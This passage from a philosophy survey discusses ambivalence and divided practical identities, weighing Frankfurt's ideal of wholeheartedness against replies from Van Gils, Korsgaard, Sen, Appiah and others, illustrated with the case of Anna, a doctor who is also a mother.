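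Unlike someone who resists a spiteful wish, Agamemnon identifies with both sides of his conflict, so whatever he does, he acts against himself. Frankfurt called ambivalence "a disease of the will". He thought it tends either to paralyse people or to leave them moved by whichever desire happens to win, without really taking part in what they do. They then lack autonomy. He admitted that putting up with ambivalence is sometimes reasonable, and advised people who can't overcome it to keep their sense of humour. But he denied that ambivalence is ever desirable for its own sake.

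Korsgaard also thinks people need to unite their practical identities into a coherent whole, partly because a person has only one body and can do only one thing at a time.

### Acting with divided values

Van Gils replies that people can decide what to do, and be satisfied with who they are, without such unity. Because Anna has only one body, she must choose how to spend this evening, but she doesn't have to rank medicine and motherhood once and for all. Cares like these last for years, and no single action expresses the whole of them. A mother can miss a school performance to deal with a crisis at work, then cancel an important meeting the next week because her child is ill, without giving up either commitment. Korsgaard herself says that an identity "can take a few knocks".

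He describes two ways of acting on both sides of a conflict. The first is a compromise action, an idea he takes from Hili Razinsky. A parent might spend an hour at the meeting and an hour at the performance, and be dissatisfied with both. The second is to alternate between the two sides. Logi Gunnarsson imagines Brasco, an FBI agent who has been undercover in the mafia so long that he has come to share its values. Brasco could live as an agent in Los Angeles during the week and as a mobster in Berlin at weekends.

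Trying to unify one's identities can also do harm. Korsgaard thinks that people who repress their desires, instead of considering whether to act on them, risk losing control when temptation grows. Van Gils turns this point against her ideal of unity. If Anna tried to be only a doctor, she might refuse even to consider her wish to be at home, until it overwhelmed her. The ideal also doesn't settle which identity should take priority. Romeo could unify his identities by giving up either Juliet or his family. Korsgaard accepts that people need a further principle for balancing their aims, but leaves open what it is.

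His later article, *Is Practical Deliberation Bound by a Coherency Requirement?* (2022), considers two reasons for demanding coherence besides the fact that people can do only one thing at a time: motives themselves create pressure towards coherence, and conflicting motives make an incoherent basis for decisions. The article concludes that none of the three establishes a coherence requirement, and that people can autonomously express a conflict by acting on each side of it at different times.

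Chandra Sripada similarly allows that the self can be a mosaic of conflicting cares. On this view, Anna would express herself whether she went to the conference or stayed home. D. Justin Coates defends ambivalence more directly, arguing that it can be the right response when there is real value on both sides.

In *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, Golden objects that Frankfurt's ideal makes every inner conflict look like a defect. Golden proposes an ideal of humility, on which the self is multiple and precarious and people learn from encounters that unsettle their commitments. This ideal fits Anna's loyalty, which she examined only after it clashed with her honesty. It fits less well if she goes over the same conflict for twenty years and learns nothing new.

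People can also be content with a conflict. Van Gils imagines a woman from an orthodox religious community who discovers she is a lesbian. She can't reconcile her faith with her sexuality and isn't willing to give up either. She may come to accept the conflict as part of who she is and have no wish to change. She would then be satisfied in the sense Frankfurt described in 1992, even though her will is divided.

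### The best reply for Frankfurt

Frankfurt's defenders can answer that many of these examples don't involve ambivalence in his sense. A working parent's two commitments compete for her evenings, but they aren't opposed to each other, and she could satisfy both if she had more time. An ambivalent person is for and against the same thing, so more time wouldn't help her. Brasco's case is closer to this. Taking turns seems hopeless for him, because spending the week building cases against the men he helps at weekends would defeat both of his aims.

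Van Gils also concedes that some dilemmas are too acute for his strategies. Agamemnon, for example, must either sacrifice his daughter or spare her, so he can't compromise or alternate between the two.

Even where taking turns works, it may depend on a kind of unity. Anna needs some idea of which evenings belong to her family and what counts as an emergency at the hospital. If she endorses this arrangement without reservation, Frankfurt could call her wholehearted about it, even though neither commitment always takes priority. He could say the same of the religious woman if she is truly content. But if her faith still condemns her relationships, part of her wants her to change, and it is doubtful that she is satisfied.

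This is a strong reply, but it makes Frankfurt's ideal much less demanding, because a person can be wholehearted while her values still compete. It also leaves governing one's life distinct from having values of one's own. Suppose the religious woman stays with her partner and still believes it is a sin. This conflict may make her plans fragile and her decisions painful, so she may govern her life less fully than someone at peace with their choices. But her faith and her love are both still her own, unlike an addict's unwelcome craving, because she would defend each of them and would feel its loss as a loss of part of herself.

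The conflicts between Anna's roles as a doctor and a parent are usually milder. If she has to tell a departing patient about an error on the evening of her daughter's party, she can leave the party for an hour. She can make a compromise like that without deciding which role matters more in general.

Now suppose Anna's daughter falls seriously ill and needs full-time care for years, so Anna has to give up medicine. She can't compromise or alternate between the two. She may grieve for her work and still have no doubt about what to do. Grieving for what she gives up is different from opposing the choice, so even a conflict this severe need not divide her will.

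A mother would have a divided will, as Frankfurt describes it, if part of her came to wish that she had never had children while the rest of her loved them. She would be both for and against being a mother, and might resent spending her evenings at home but feel guilty when she went out. She could still look after her children reliably, and few people would conclude that her love for them wasn't her own.

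### Many identities and their priority

Amartya Sen treats divided identities as a problem of choice. In *Identity and Violence* (2006), he argues that everyone belongs to many groups, and that violence often grows out of the illusion that just one of them, such as a religion or nation, defines who a person is. He describes himself as an Indian citizen, an economist, a feminist and a non-believer, among other things.

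In *Duties of social identity?*, Madva, Gasdaglis and Doberneck (2023) divide Sen's account of setting priorities into two steps. A person decides which of her identities matter to her, then how much each matters in a given situation. For a French vegetarian living in America, being vegetarian may matter more at a dinner and being French more at the consulate. Identities can also compete within one situation. A Londoner who is a fiscal conservative may want better public transport for her city but also want to keep public spending down. For Sen, reasoning about such priorities is a responsibility as well as a freedom.

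Some communitarian philosophers object that people discover their identities rather than choose them. In *Identity and Commitment*, Davis (2004) describes Sen's reply that people can make choices from whatever position they are already in, without first setting aside all their identities. Anna didn't choose to be her parents' daughter, but she can choose how much weight to give their expectations. Sen connects this kind of choice with the ability to examine one's own values and aims. This is close to Watson's view that people question some of their values by relying on other values they hold.

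Appiah (2008), in *Sen's Identities*, agrees that people have to decide how much their identities matter. But he adds that an identity comes with "norms of identification", which are expectations about how people of that kind should behave, and that other people enforce these norms. Anna's colleagues might think badly of a mother who misses a birthday for a conference but not of a father who does the same. She can reject their standard but may still suffer for breaking it.

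Appiah's main criticism is that Sen expects too much of reason. He cites psychological research suggesting that the reasons people give are often rationalisations, and that situations explain behaviour better than values do. One example is Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment at Stanford, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners within days. Later researchers have heavily criticised the experiment, but the libel case study gives some support to the point about rationalisation, since the students who judged the case revised their reasons as they came to favour one side.

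Appiah also doubts that recognising many identities would make people more tolerant. A strict Salafi Muslim can agree that he has several identities and still believe that his religion determines what he must do in most areas of life. Appiah also does not expect reminding people of a shared identity to help much once a conflict like the one in Rwanda has begun.

These are good objections to Sen's hopes for preventing violence. They count less against his claim that people ought to think about their priorities, since people can have a responsibility that they often fail to meet. Sen may still ask too much if he expects people to settle their priorities whenever they act. On Levi's theory, Anna could choose between the conference and the birthday without having settled her priorities.

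Madva and colleagues object that Sen treats identities as separable. Asking a Black feminist whether she prioritizes being Black or being a feminist assumes that the two are distinct and that other people have already fixed what each means. Anna's roles can be just as hard to separate. If her daughter has a high fever at the party, Anna responds as a doctor and a mother at once. She notices the symptoms because of her training, and they frighten her because the child is hers.

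The same objection applies to the conference. Before Anna ranks being a scientist against being a mother, she can ask who decided that a serious scientist must attend in person, or that a good mother never misses a birthday. If she concludes neither is true, she might give her talk by video from home or hold the party a day late.
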